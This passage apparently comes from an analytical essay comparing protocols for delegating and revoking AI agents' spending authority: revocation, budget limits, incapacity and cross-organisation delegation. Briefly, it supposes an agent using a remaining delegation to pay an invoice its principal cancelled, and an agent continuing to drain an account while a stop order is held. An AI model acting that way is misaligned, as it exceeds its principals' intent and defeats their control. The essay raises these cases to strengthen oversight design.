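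When C authorises D, D's receipt names C's receipt as its only parent and must permit fewer actions than C's does. If C may pay several suppliers, it can let D pay one of them, but if C may pay only one, it can't pass that permission on. The checking procedure verifies the parent's signature, dates and scope, but doesn't look up whether the parent has been revoked. Revoking C's receipt therefore stops D only if the revocation registry also lists D's receipt.

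### One withdrawal under two designs

The Agent Passport System and the Authority Protocol differ most in where they keep authority. Suppose A withdraws after C has spent 60 units under G3 and authorised D to transfer 40.

In the Agent Passport System, each delegation has exactly one parent. C can hold both G3 and G4, but G5 must derive from only one of them, say G3. When A revokes G3, the system must produce a signed revocation record for G3, another for G5 that refers to the first, and a final record once both are safely stored. D then loses its authority and its transfer fails, even though C still has B's support. VERA identifies this weakness in single-parent trees. C can give D a new delegation under G4 if G4 allows another level.

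C can also keep paying under G4, and the draft settles how much. Before a payment of q units, the gateway reserves q against every limited delegation d in the chosen chain, or against none of them. It needs

committed(d) + reserved(d) + q ≤ limit(d) for every such d,

where committed(d) is what agents have already spent under d and reserved(d) is what the gateway has set aside for payments in progress. C's 60 units count against G3 and G1, and leave G4 and G2 untouched. C can therefore spend another 100, for a total of 160. If the firm wanted both planners to share one budget, it could issue a single delegation above G1 and G2, because a limit covers everything below it. But that limit would also cap what A and B spend through other agents.

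The Authority Protocol starts from a versioned record of who in the organisation may do what. Blackburn and colleagues write that "an agent holds no authority of its own"; a person or an organisation grants it. For example, the firm's finance director could authorise C to pay approved suppliers up to 100 units in total, while A and B just send C their invoices. A's withdrawal would then be only a request to the director, who could narrow C's grant, suspend it or leave it unchanged.

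Each time C proposes a payment, the system calculates a digest of that exact payment, checks the firm's record, and reserves the money. It then issues a single-use credential that lasts seconds or minutes. C has 40 units left, whichever planner sent the invoice. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, two $4,000 proposals arrive together when an agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left, and only one goes through. The agent in that example also may not delegate. Under such a grant, D would never have had any authority, and C would have to send the transfer itself.

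After the same withdrawal, C may spend another 100 units under one design and 40 under the other. In the Agent Passport System, A created G3 with a signature and can end it with another, so the budget depends on the chain of signatures. In the Authority Protocol, a signed grant is evidence of a past decision, and the firm's current record determines whether C may pay now.

The tree suits the firm better if its planners work independently. A can stop work it asked for without waiting for the director, and doing so can't interrupt B's invoices. However, the draft doesn't link a delegation to particular invoices, so C could still choose G4 to pay an invoice that A has cancelled. The receipt would name G4, so the firm could discover the misuse afterwards.

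The central record suits a firm that wants one budget and one place to change it. A change there affects every grant that depends on it, so no cascade has to be delivered. But every payment then depends on the same system, and Blackburn and colleagues list a compromise of ChainIT's issuing infrastructure among the remaining risks. The tree also relies on a central service, despite its signatures. Pidlisnyi requires one ledger that puts all spending in order, because without it a gateway can't establish how much of a budget remains.

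### One governance layer or a small common core

The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that existing standards carry delegated authority without specifying when an agent may still use it. It proposes a single governance layer that would work with OAuth and the other frameworks. The layer would require a check when the agent acts, and would treat a task's lifetime as separate from a credential's. In the Foundation's example, refreshing a token at 3 a.m. doesn't renew the authority for a job set up at 9 a.m. the day before.

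The layer would also track "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a grant can still direct or stop the agent. The Foundation defines five states, from normal to permanently incapacitated.

The most widely used protocols leave some hard cases open. Under OAuth's revocation standard, a request that cancels one token also cancels related ones "if applicable", which leaves much to each server. In MCP and A2A, cancellation is only a request. Other specifications do settle some rules of delegation. UCAN specifies who may revoke a grant and makes revocation permanent, and XACML specifies how to combine a permission with a ban. The Agent Passport System, AEGIS and Nelson's protocol all require a check when the agent acts, but none of the three is an adopted standard.

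The Foundation discusses both UCAN and XACML, and makes the narrower criticism that existing frameworks omit purpose and human capacity. MAD partly addresses purpose, because a helper agent's session normally ends with its task, and an agent that the system keeps for reuse needs a new mandate for each task. The criticism seems right about capacity, since none of the four texts in the table has a rule for an owner who becomes too ill to supervise an agent.

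Under the proposed rule on capacity, the system would hold any new instructions from a person who seems impaired until they recover. Read literally, the rule would also hold an instruction to stop, which is a serious problem. Someone who sends frantic messages because an agent is emptying their account might look impaired, and the agent would carry on with whatever they had authorised earlier. A shared rule would need to exempt revocations and suspensions. The Foundation also does not say who has the authority to decide what state a person is in.

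Privacy is a further objection. Flanagan warns that passing on a user's intentions with a request can reveal far more than the request does, such as a medical condition or a job search the user's employer doesn't know about. A signal that someone has lost capacity would be at least as sensitive, and under the Foundation's proposal, gateways would need it when deciding whether an agent may act.

Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, a research proposal from May, would standardise much less. A signed authorisation has four parts: the agent, the issuer, the permitted actions and the conditions. The core defines only four types of condition, which are a numerical limit, a time window, a list of allowed or forbidden values, and a text pattern such as a shared prefix. Every condition has to pass. A receiver that doesn't recognise a condition, or lacks the data to test it, must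 refuse. It may add restrictions of its own but can't relax the issuer's, so

permitted actions = issuer's authorisation ∩ receiver's policy.

The attraction is that two receivers with the same authorisation, request and policy should reach the same decision, even if they run different software. A bank and a hospital can keep different approval rules, and an industry can add new types of condition without older software ignoring them. For revocation, Madhira requires receivers to check an authorisation's status each time, and revoking a parent ends everything derived from it. Each deployment chooses how to publish the status.

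Madhira also advises against delegation between organisations. Instead, D's employer would authorise D, and the firm would buy the transfer as a service, so each company would answer for its own agent. That makes responsibility clearer, though the firm would still have to give D permission directly to draw on the firm's account.

Several of the hard cases fall outside the small core. Madhira has a receiver evaluate the two planners' authorisations separately and then apply its own policy on which ones it needs. One bank might accept either authorisation while another requires both, so A's withdrawal would stop C at the second bank but not the first, even with identical documents. Cumulative budgets also fall outside the core. A numerical condition tests one request at a time, so a limit of 100 units allows two payments of 60. Madhira leaves running totals to optional extensions, even though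 the proposal's opening discussion includes an agent that may spend up to $2,000 per order and $50,000 per week.

A small core still seems the better place to start, because companies can agree on it sooner and test whether their software follows it. It would need a few more fields, though, to state whether one grantor is enough, whether a later grant adds to an earlier one or replaces it, and which ledger keeps the running total. A receiver's policy can't supply these, because only the grantor knows what it intended. Each receiver can decide for itself how old a saved status may be and which payments need a person's approval, since those depend on how much risk it will accept. Rules on incapacity could be a separate extension for agents that act for private individuals, since a firm whose director is incapacitated can appoint another.
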